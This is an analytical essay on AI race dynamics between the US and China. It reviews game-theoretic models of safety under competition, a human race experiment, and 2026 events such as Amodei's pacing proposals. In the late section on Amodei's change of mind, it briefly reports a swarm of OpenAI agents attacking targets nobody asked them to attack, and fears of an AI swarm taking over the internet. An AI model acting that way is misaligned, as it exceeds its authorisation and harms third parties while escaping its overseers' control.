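The effect of extra teams depends on how much skill matters compared with carelessness. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives a disaster risk of 56 percent for two teams and 72 percent for five. With capabilities spread between 0 and 6, the risk is 2 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five, because only weak teams cut corners in this case and a weak team seldom beats four others. When all teams know each other's capabilities, as they do when there is a known lead, adding teams always raises the risk and a bigger lead always lowers it until it reaches zero.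 On this point the paper supports Anthropic. The formula's enmity term would have given Ding better support, since he also argues that chip controls damage cooperation.

### What happens when both sides learn the gap

Armstrong and colleagues also found that bitter rivals are safer when they don't know each other's capabilities. That would be a problem for anyone who wants a lead to reassure the leader and discourage the follower, since both effects depend on the rivals knowing about the lead.

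The finding depends on an extreme assumption, that the side with even a slightly higher score is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), the published version of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let luck affect who wins. A number m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much an advantage counts. A side whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)). A side with an advantage of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5, and 98 percent when m is 20.

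Learning the true gap then leads two close rivals to cut safety drastically, because both see that a small cut could win. If they learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the follower sees that even reckless haste would probably fail and the leader sees that it doesn't need to hurry. In the 2022 draft, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that level, a side with an advantage of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time.

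This is decent support for the view that a large American lead would ease the pressure to race, provided both governments know about it. It also means that estimates of the gap can do harm. In July 2026, some analysts thought the American lead was down to a few weeks. A government that believed them had more reason to cut corners on safety than one that had heard no estimate.

Emery and colleagues suggest that how decisive a race is depends on where progress in AI comes from. If progress comes mostly from adding computing power to known methods, the side with more chips can be fairly sure of winning. If it comes from ideas nobody can plan for, a follower has a real chance of winning whatever it does about safety. In their model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, so a country whose advantage is mainly in compute can't count on a safe race unless its lead is also wide.

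### When a follower gambles

In the simplest model, the follower lets the leader win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, gives the follower more choices. The race runs over many periods, and in each one a state can either wait or deploy a dangerous technology. Knowledge has three levels, and a state that reaches the third can deploy safely and win. Below that level, it can deploy either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. Each side's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses, and 0 if it wins.

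In one of the paper's examples, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build causes a disaster 11 percent of the time. Suppose each attempt by a follower also has a 3 percent chance of winning the race, and that if neither happens, it can try again. If it keeps trying, and neither side learns anything in the meantime, the race ends in disaster 11 times out of 14, or 79 percent of the time. A follower that is otherwise sure to lose will still take this gamble if enmity is above 0.79, because losing is then worse for it than the gamble. If its attempts won only half a percent of the time, 96 percent of such races would end in disaster, and hardly any follower would try.

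A follower gambles only if it hates losing and has a decent chance of winning with the capability it already has. Stafford and colleagues find that when both conditions hold, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie, because a follower that caught up could get the same performance more safely and would take less risk. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits instead of gambling, and a tie is more dangerous. The researchers compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are level have too much to lose by cheating, but a runner slightly behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win.

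This means that moving from a tie to a moderate American lead could add danger, and moving from there to an overwhelming lead could remove it. The model doesn't measure leads in months, so we can't use it to place a lead of 12 to 24 months before or after the point of greatest danger. The hacking tests of Kimi K3 are some reason to worry that a China two years behind might be a capable follower, and after years of chip controls it might also be hostile.

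The leader may also respond badly. If it expects the follower to act recklessly, it has a reason to deploy early and end the race. Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help the follower catch up or help the leader pull further ahead, but they caution against treating their results as general advice to do either. They think reducing enmity may work better.

In their model, partial progress on safety can also increase the danger. In an example with enmity at 0.3, neither side deploys while there is a gap if the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy at once. A safety method that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 would therefore lead both sides to deploy at once instead of waiting. This is less of a problem between bitter rivals, who would probably deploy anyway, so the method makes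 them safer. A leader may therefore do more good by sharing half-finished safety methods with an enemy than with a mild competitor.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a related result with a simpler model, in which two states can only pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both race when they are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, and both pause when they fear catastrophe enough. When one state is ahead, there can also be an outcome the authors call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, while the follower sees a small chance to overtake.

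In that situation, a lead makes only the leader hold back. The follower joins in if it comes to fear an uncontrolled superintelligence more. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. But the one-sided result does little to help their case, which makes it easier to take seriously.

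### A leader that stops and waits

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two rivals would slow down without a government making them. The rivals are profit-maximising firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the most capable AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) stays the same or rises as the AI gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and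 shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because each gains from its own progress and loses some of that to its rival's. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α. These two amounts divide the outcomes into three regions:

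- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing from a tie is not an equilibrium.
- If it is between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a race in which both always go at full speed is not.

If α = 2, β = 1 and the threshold rises at half of racing speed (g = 0.5), the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. A constant hazard of 0.9 whenever AI is above the threshold lies between them, so either outcome is possible. If faster safety research raised g to 0.9, the amounts would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard would rule out the full-speed race. Faster safety research favours pacing because firms then have less speed to gain by racing. When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant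 rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the follower races and the leader slows down. In one of the paper's examples, the leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly at the threshold, and the follower has 0.10. The leader moves at half speed and the follower at full speed, so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. From then on both pace, and neither is in danger.

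The same slowdown fails if the leader expects the follower to keep racing after catching up. The leader then earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down for a while, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but it's enough to make the leader race.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium differs sharply from what Anthropic has in mind, because the leader's restraint brings about cooperation by letting the follower catch up. The follower never slows down while it is behind. It even has a reason to hurry, since the sooner it catches up, the more attractive waiting is for the leader. In this equilibrium, a leader could not get both a follower that paces itself and a permanent lead.

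The leader doesn't always wait, either. If AI is already far above the safety threshold, the leader races forever, because pausing would mean giving up too much growth while the AI it had already built remained dangerous. How a country gets its lead therefore matters. If it gets ahead by building AI far more capable than anyone can make safe, it may no longer want to stop. Getting ahead by slowing its rival doesn't move it any further from safety, but may make the rival hostile.

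Pacing is also harder when firms can hide their progress. If a new model becomes public only after a delay of L, a firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. With a six-month delay and g at one half, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. In the simplest version of the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Pacing survives any delay when the hazard is high enough, and never starts when the hazard is too low.

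Anthropic's Mythos model is an example of such a delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress. American companies might agree to that among themselves, but Beijing and Washington seem less likely to let each other's evaluators into their best laboratories.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), their companion paper, assumes that stopping is permanent. When the risk is high, each firm would stop if and only if its rival stopped. If neither can see well what the other is doing, the result is a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to stop first.

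### What people did in a race

These models assume that players calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play such a race. They recruited 471 participants online and matched them in pairs, each playing a technology company. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

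The player furthest ahead at the end won a prize worth £2 but then risked losing everything earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

After exclusions, Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs, leaving out the first round. Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. They had predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's general taste for risk would show in their choices, but neither prediction held. The findings about being ahead or behind are weaker evidence because they come from analyses the researchers ran afterwards.

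In the fullest of those analyses, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 43 percent of the time when one step ahead and 57 percent when one step behind. This effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant without an adjustment for what each player did in the first round (p = 0.113).

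The effect also changes direction, so the paper's title overstates its findings. For players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, being further ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler analysis that averages over all situations also found slightly more Unsafe play among players who were ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that people get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the players in front include many who like to take risks.

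The rival's last move was a much better predictor of a player's choice. In the simpler analysis, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.3 times the odds of doing the same. If governments behave at all like this, the leader's conduct may influence the follower more than the size of the lead does. But the researchers warn that these associations may not be causal, since each choice depends on everything both players did before it.

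The race also left out some things that matter between countries. Unsafe choices could cause a setback only for the player who made them, and only if that player won or tied. A player who was hopelessly behind could therefore choose Unsafe for the higher pay without any risk, which could produce more Unsafe play among those behind even if nobody was trying to catch up. The leads were a few steps in a race of about nine rounds, the stakes were a few pounds, and the players couldn't talk or make deals. Replacing the people with AI doesn't remove these limits, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models play the same game with more extreme strategies than people do.

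### One prize, known positions and a shared disaster

Most of these races end when somebody wins. That fits Aschenbrenner's picture of a decisive moment better than Anthropic's picture of a continuing contest. Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took a long time to spread through economies and armies. Electricity, for instance, took decades to change militaries. If AI is like that, the side that comes second loses less, so both sides have less reason to neglect safety, whatever the size of the lead. The follower also has less reason to give up, because there is no point at which the leader wins and the contest ends.

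*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equally placed AI companies to estimate how much the prize for winning matters. When the companies race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, removing the contest for commercial leadership eliminates over 90 percent of the extra risk from racing. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, it eliminates 69 percent. These shares fall to 65 and 44 percent when Gan averages over the order in which the model removes the causes of racing. The inputs are illustrative, and the model can't test the effect of a lead directly because no company is ahead. But it suggests that making victory less valuable would greatly reduce the danger even if no company's position changed.

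The formula for the leader's safety also assumes that both sides know the gap, but estimates of it vary widely. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader believes its lead is 0.4 when it is really 0.2. The leader chooses a safety of 0.8, and a follower that knows the true gap overtakes it with a safety just under 0.6. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 40 percent. If the leader had known its true lead, it would have cut its precautions to stay in front, and the chance of disaster would have been 60 percent. A mistake that is bad for the leading country can therefore make the world safer, which is one reason to judge a lead's value to that country separately from its effect on the world's safety.

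The models also assume that a disaster would hurt both sides and that both fear it. In most of them, the risk comes mainly from the side that deploys first. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's carelessness matters, and a lead offers less protection if the follower's AI can cause a catastrophe while still behind.

In the formula, the leader's safety depends heavily on the follower's fear. A follower that didn't believe in the danger at all would drop every precaution to win. The leader's safety could then be no higher than its lead, so in the original example it would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Convincing such a follower that the danger is real would double the leader's safety, as much as doubling the lead would, without the hostility that chip controls may bring.

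## Does being ahead weaken the will to hold back?

In the race models, a leader with spare time uses it for safety because no other use would benefit it more. A real government or company may find other uses for the time. A lead could weaken restraint in four ways. People may come to see the lead as an asset that any pause would waste. Victory may look close enough to justify a final effort to win. Limits that bind both countries may disadvantage the leader more than the follower. And a lead over China gives no spare time to American companies that are racing each other.

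The United States in the autumn of 2026 is a useful test, though only one case. The country was ahead in AI, its president often said so, and the head of one of its leading AI companies asked the whole industry to slow down.

### "Leading by a lot"

In May, President Trump was already using the lead as a reason for inaction. The South China Morning Post reported that he had called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead". The order would have asked developers to submit new models for voluntary government review up to 90 days before release. Two weeks later he signed a version that reduced this to 30 days, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If concern for the lead was the real reason, it shortened the review period by two-thirds but didn't eliminate the review.

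Trump went further on 26 September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, when he told reporters the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI and gave the US lead as his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Anthropic expects a large lead to make engagement with China easier, but Trump, who believed he had one, gave it as his reason for refusing. It isn't clear what he was refusing, since "integrate" might mean merging research programmes, which hardly anyone proposes, and he and Xi had agreed at the summit to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. But three days later he also rejected working with Xi on governing AI, according to KSL's *Trump says working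 with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, and that is much closer to the cooperation Anthropic has in mind.

It's harder to tell whether the lead caused the refusal or just supplied a reason for it. Trump had used the same phrase, "by a lot", in January. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated the statement half true because the lead in chips was commanding but experts put the lead in models at a few months. Politicians who worry about falling behind also argue against slowing down. In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and heavy regulation "because we'll lose the race to China". Writers at Lawfare collected similar warnings from a tech lobbyist, a trade group and advertisements supporting a ten-year ban on state AI rules. If people recommend speed whether the country is ahead, level or behind, the size of the lead can't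 have much effect on what they recommend.

Anthropic's *2028* paper may weaken the will to hold back by describing the present task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". Anthropic means that Washington shouldn't help China catch up, and it isn't arguing against safety measures. But a government that has heard for months how valuable its lead is might well think a pause would squander it too.

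### When winning looks close

On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his call for a slowdown, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help deal with AI's risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

Seeking a lead is a reasonable response to some risks. If the danger is that China's military uses superior AI against democracies, an American lead reduces it. Amodei shares this fear and adds, in a passage Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, which American companies are working to prevent. But winning does not stop the winner's own AI from escaping control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

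Does a leader hurry more as victory gets closer? Gan's model of competing AI companies has a formula that can help. A company that is L months ahead of two level rivals wins the commercial prize with probability

p = e^(0.075 × L) / (e^(0.075 × L) + 2).

The prize is worth three times what each surviving company keeps whether or not it wins. If p is the leader's chance of winning, finishing a month sooner raises its expected payoff by 0.25 + 7.5 × 3p(1 − p)/(3p + 1) percent, before counting any added danger. The 0.25 comes from impatience and the rest from better odds of winning. Gan mostly studies companies that start level, but the same formula gives these values for a head start.

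| Head start | Chance of winning | Extra chance from finishing a month sooner | Gain in expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1.7 points | 2.8% |
| 6 months | 44% | 1.8 points | 2.6% |
| 12 months | 55% | 1.9 points | 2.3% |
| 24 months | 75% | 1.4 points | 1.5% |

With a lead of six or 12 months, a month of hurry raises the leader's chance of winning slightly more than it would in a level race, which gives some support to the idea of a last push. But the leader also has more to lose in a catastrophe, so the gain from hurrying is a smaller share of its expected payoff. With a six-month lead, the incentive to hurry is almost the same as in a level race, but at 24 months, the top of the range Anthropic hopes for, it is about 44 percent weaker, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

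That result depends on the leader believing a catastrophe is possible. A leader who doesn't believe this will consider only the chance of winning, and a moderate lead will then make rushing more attractive. Trump has called the fear that AI threatens humanity a hoax.

Timing may also make it harder to hold back. Gan's main scenario assumes that AI progress speeds up so much that half the progress in the 18-month dangerous period comes in its last three months, and that those months contain three-quarters of the danger. If these assumptions are about right, the leader would need to hold back when the prize was only a few weeks away, after getting that far by not holding back.

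### Limits that cost the leader more

Trump said he objected to governing AI with Xi because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. Whether that is true depends on what kind of limit they agreed on.

Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If both agree to stop at a fixed level of capability, the leader gets there first and waits, and its lead disappears when the follower arrives six months later. If both agree instead to halve their speed, the lead grows to 12 months because the follower needs twice as long to cover the same ground. An equal cap on compute would be the worst of these three agreements for the United States. If it has nine units of compute and China has one, a cap of one unit each would take away eight-ninths of American compute and none of China's.

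So a leader has good reason to resist some mutual limits but little reason to resist others, because only some would shrink its lead. The simplest rules to write down, such as "no model above this level", would shrink it most.

The follower may also slow down without agreeing to anything. The newsletter article *America First* argues that if Chinese open models depend heavily on American ones, coordinated pacing by American labs would probably slow those models too. American companies could also release new capabilities more slowly while their internal work continued at about its usual speed. The article admits that this is speculation, and the argument depends on poor estimates of how much Chinese labs copy. Some critics are sure that a slowdown would help China instead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's instincts about winning. Whether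 a slowdown would help China depends on how long it lasted and how much China slowed down too.

### Rivals at home

As Thorbecke observed, the strongest pressure on American companies may come from each other, and a lead over China doesn't relieve it. In his November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

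Gan tries to separate this rivalry from other causes of haste by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. (A reduction of 1 percent here means that the sum of the monthly risks falls by 0.01.) Three labs under a single rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent, just enough to make up for their impatience. Three racing labs would each require 8.3 percent, or 33 times as much. Impatience again accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds and ignores the harm to the other two. The remaining 7.5 comes from rivalry for the prize.

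Gan got that last number by assuming that racing labs put half their compute into research on stronger models, then working out how strong the rivalry must be to make them do it, so the number isn't a measurement of rivalry. The model supports a more modest conclusion, that if labs are racing this hard despite this much danger, impatience and indifference to others can't explain it.

In the same model, with China left out, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

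A lead over China would, however, give the American government room to impose a common rule on the companies. Gan considers rules that delay the end of the dangerous period by at most 12 months. The best of these cuts research on stronger models to 7.7 percent of compute, lengthens the period from 18 months to 30, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. The smallest lead Anthropic hopes for is also 12 months. With that lead, the United States could adopt the rule and finish about level with China, if its estimate of the gap were right and China kept its usual speed. Without the rule, the companies would race at full speed despite the lead, and the risk would stay at 75 percent.

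Gan also finds a way to end the rivalry between labs without limiting their speed. If every lab immediately published its discoveries about making models stronger, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together. But foreign rivals could read the discoveries too, so the remedy that does the most to ease the race at home would also give away much of the country's lead.

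### The companies ask to slow down

Some of the leaders do want to hold back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes that companies first give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some useful forms of this coordination face legal obstacles, so the companies would need the government's help. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking into account how hard it is to check compliance.

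Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, along with Satya Nadella of Microsoft, supported the idea by that evening. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

This is evidence against the idea that leaders lose interest in restraint. It also fits with rivals being unwilling to slow down alone. Each company can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still keep racing until there is one, much as the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model waits only if it expects its rival to stop racing too. Until a government enacts a limit, a company gives up very little by supporting it in public.

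The companies' first joint commitment did not address the speed of AI development. On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. It is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump had repeated that same morning that he wanted to keep America's lead. The accord doesn't threaten that lead, which may be why his White House could sponsor it and Nvidia could sign it.

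Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. The paper tests a much stronger measure, which requires every lab to raise the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The labs respond by raising the share for research on stronger models from 50 to 75 percent, taking the compute from their customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to about 54 percent, so safety work is well worth doing even when it makes the labs bolder. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

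### What six weeks bought

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its parameters. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

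In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where he works, to estimate how much the six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, because Anthropic's research continues while the run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

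If a six-week delay postpones dangerous AI by two or three days, it shortens the United States' lead very little, and critics who call such measures a gift to China have almost nothing to worry about. But it also gains almost no time. It may still do good in ways not included in the forecast, since better security makes theft harder, and theft could remove far more of the lead than the delay does.

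Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the company's full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, assuming, generously, that the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model.

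Anthropic accepts 14 days on its own but wants 60 to 90 for everyone, as one would expect from a company with rivals close behind. In Gan's model, if one of three equal labs slows down a little, the other two don't change their speed, and if it slows down a lot, they slow down only part of the way. A lab that held back alone would therefore lose ground to its rivals and gain much less safety than a common rule would bring.

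So far Anthropic seems to have lost little. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have liked the plan, or may have concluded that it would change little. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that besides the delay, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from work on stronger models to alignment and safety, which is probably a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

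### Who should set the pace?

Companies that slow themselves down also decide how much slowing is enough, and Karpf thinks that decision shouldn't be theirs. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and concludes that government should regulate the industry instead of trusting it to police itself. Amodei would accept much of this, since he is asking for legislation. They differ more over how much say a company like Anthropic should have in the rules.

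Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy the leader's good practices. For this to work well, a company has to stay near the front. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by staying there, Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He also thinks the standard at the top is still far too low. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up its rivals.

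Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States has a much shorter lead than that. He would have the country pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

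Amodei rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, but in September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He also holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. By his own numbers, then, a lead of six to 12 months would not allow a delay of one to two years. China would also have to slow down, or the lead would have to grow.

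Even Amodei, the most prominent American advocate of restraint, wants to enlarge the US lead before giving up much of it. In his September essay proposing a slowdown, he also asks Washington to tighten the chip controls and close the ways around them. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof of a pursuit of "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

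### The same lead, opposite conclusions

In September 2026, Trump thought the American lead in AI was large and took it as a reason not to slow down, while Amodei put it at months and asked for a slowdown. If a larger lead made people more willing to slow down, Trump should have been the more willing of the two. The clearest difference between them is that Amodei thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and Trump says he doesn't.

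Amodei's change of mind about pausing supports the same conclusion, because a larger American lead was not among his reasons. He writes that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

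He does bring up the lead later in his argument, when critics object that China will catch up. In November, as Mowshowitz summarises it, he answered that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Someone who already wants to slow down can use this argument to answer the objection, but it gives no reason to slow down to someone who sees no danger.

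The lead hasn't stopped other Americans from wanting restraint either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73 percent worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Gold (2026) described the administration and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that development must accelerate without government ground rules (*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*).

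All this suggests that a lead makes restraint possible but doesn't cause it. The lead has never been close to 24 months since Epoch's record began, so nobody has seen how American leaders would behave with a lead that long. Gan's formula gives some reason to think a company that far ahead would feel less rushed. But American companies would still be racing each other, and would need a common rule before they could use the time the lead gave them.

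## When can a leader and a follower strike a bargain?

A leader that wants its rival to accept limits has to offer something the rival prefers to racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one such offer, in which the follower gives up its pursuit of the most powerful AI and the leader shares its lesser discoveries in return. It also tests whether a larger lead makes a deal easier. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft from July, and no later version seems to have appeared, so its results may not be final.

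### What each side gives and gets

In the model, two states add to their knowledge of AI one discovery at a time, and the leader starts several discoveries ahead. In each period, a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. The research produces a discovery with probability ν, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each new discovery at the frontier has a small chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, in every period, the winner gains τ and the loser loses κ.

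Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The leader gets α per period from a discovery that only it has, and each side gets α/2 once the follower has it as well. Sharing a discovery therefore reduces the leader's payoff by α/2 per period from then on and raises the follower's by the same amount. The follower also avoids the risk of accidents, because the leader has already tested what it shares.

Under the deal, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. The follower does no research. If either side breaks the deal, it ends for good. The follower accepts that it will lose the race, but it gets steadily better technology without paying for research. The leader is certain to win, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is doing research.

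Stafford and Trager suggest that, in practice, a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or release particular advances on a schedule. Either would mean sharing much more than safety methods, because the follower is giving up its own research and wants useful technology in return.

### When a lead is too large

As the gap between them widens, the follower becomes more willing to accept this deal, but the leader becomes less willing because it is more confident of winning without sharing anything.

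If ordinary discoveries are worth little, the leader's reluctance to make a deal doesn't matter, because a follower with almost no chance of winning won't pay for research and drops out anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect, and it supports the idea that a large lead can end a race.

If discoveries are valuable enough, the follower keeps doing research even if it has no chance of winning the race. In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.9, so a discovery that the leader already has is worth 0.45 per period to the follower. The states value each period at 95 percent of the one before, so the discovery is worth 0.45 × 0.95/0.05, or 8.55, in total. A period of research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, so it is worth 3.42 on average, which is more than the 1.25 the follower gives up to do it, including expected losses from accidents.

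The leader also gains 8.55 by keeping one discovery to itself. It shares only if it would lose more than that by breaking the deal, mainly because breaking it would give the follower a chance to win. In the example, winning is worth 5 more per period than losing (τ = 1 and κ = 4). The results depend on the gap as follows.

| Leader's head start | Does the leader accept? | Does the follower accept? | Result |
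|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Yes | No | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | No | Yes | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. The effect appears only when the stakes are high. If the harm from losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader never would, because it doesn't fear losing enough.

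Roussel and colleagues find the reverse for a mutual pause, which is more stable when the winner's advantage is smaller. The two results are compatible because a pause requires the leader to give up the prize, which is easier when the prize is small. The sharing deal lets the leader keep the prize, and the leader gains more from protecting a large one.

The Goldilocks effect has an important exception. If accidents do enough harm relative to the benefits of discoveries, the leader will share even with a follower far behind, just to stop it from doing dangerous research. A leader that no longer fears defeat may therefore still want a deal if it fears its rival's accidents.

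For the United States and China, Anthropic's own paper suggests that ordinary advances bring large benefits. It warns that China could gain economic and military advantages by adopting AI widely, even if its models were slightly behind the best. If that is true, China would probably continue its research however far behind it fell, and a very large American lead might only remove Washington's reason to make a deal. But the theoretical model measures a lead in discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries equal a month's lead. We therefore can't use it to judge whether a lead of six to nine months, or of 12 to 24, is too large.

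### Why the follower can't rely on being paid

Stafford and Trager find that when the leader pays the follower to stay out of the race instead of sharing technology with it, the deal often fails because of a commitment problem.

Suppose a follower that is ten discoveries behind would give up by itself. Once the lead reaches ten, the leader can stop paying the follower not to race. When the lead is nine, the follower sees that the payments are about to end, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at nine. The same reasoning applies at eight, seven, and so on back to the beginning, so the two sides never make the deal. One large payment at the start fails too, because the follower can take the money and race anyway.

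Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the gap doesn't widen. If the leader stops sharing, the follower is no further behind than when the deal began and can go back to racing. The leader keeps its promise because it fears that response.

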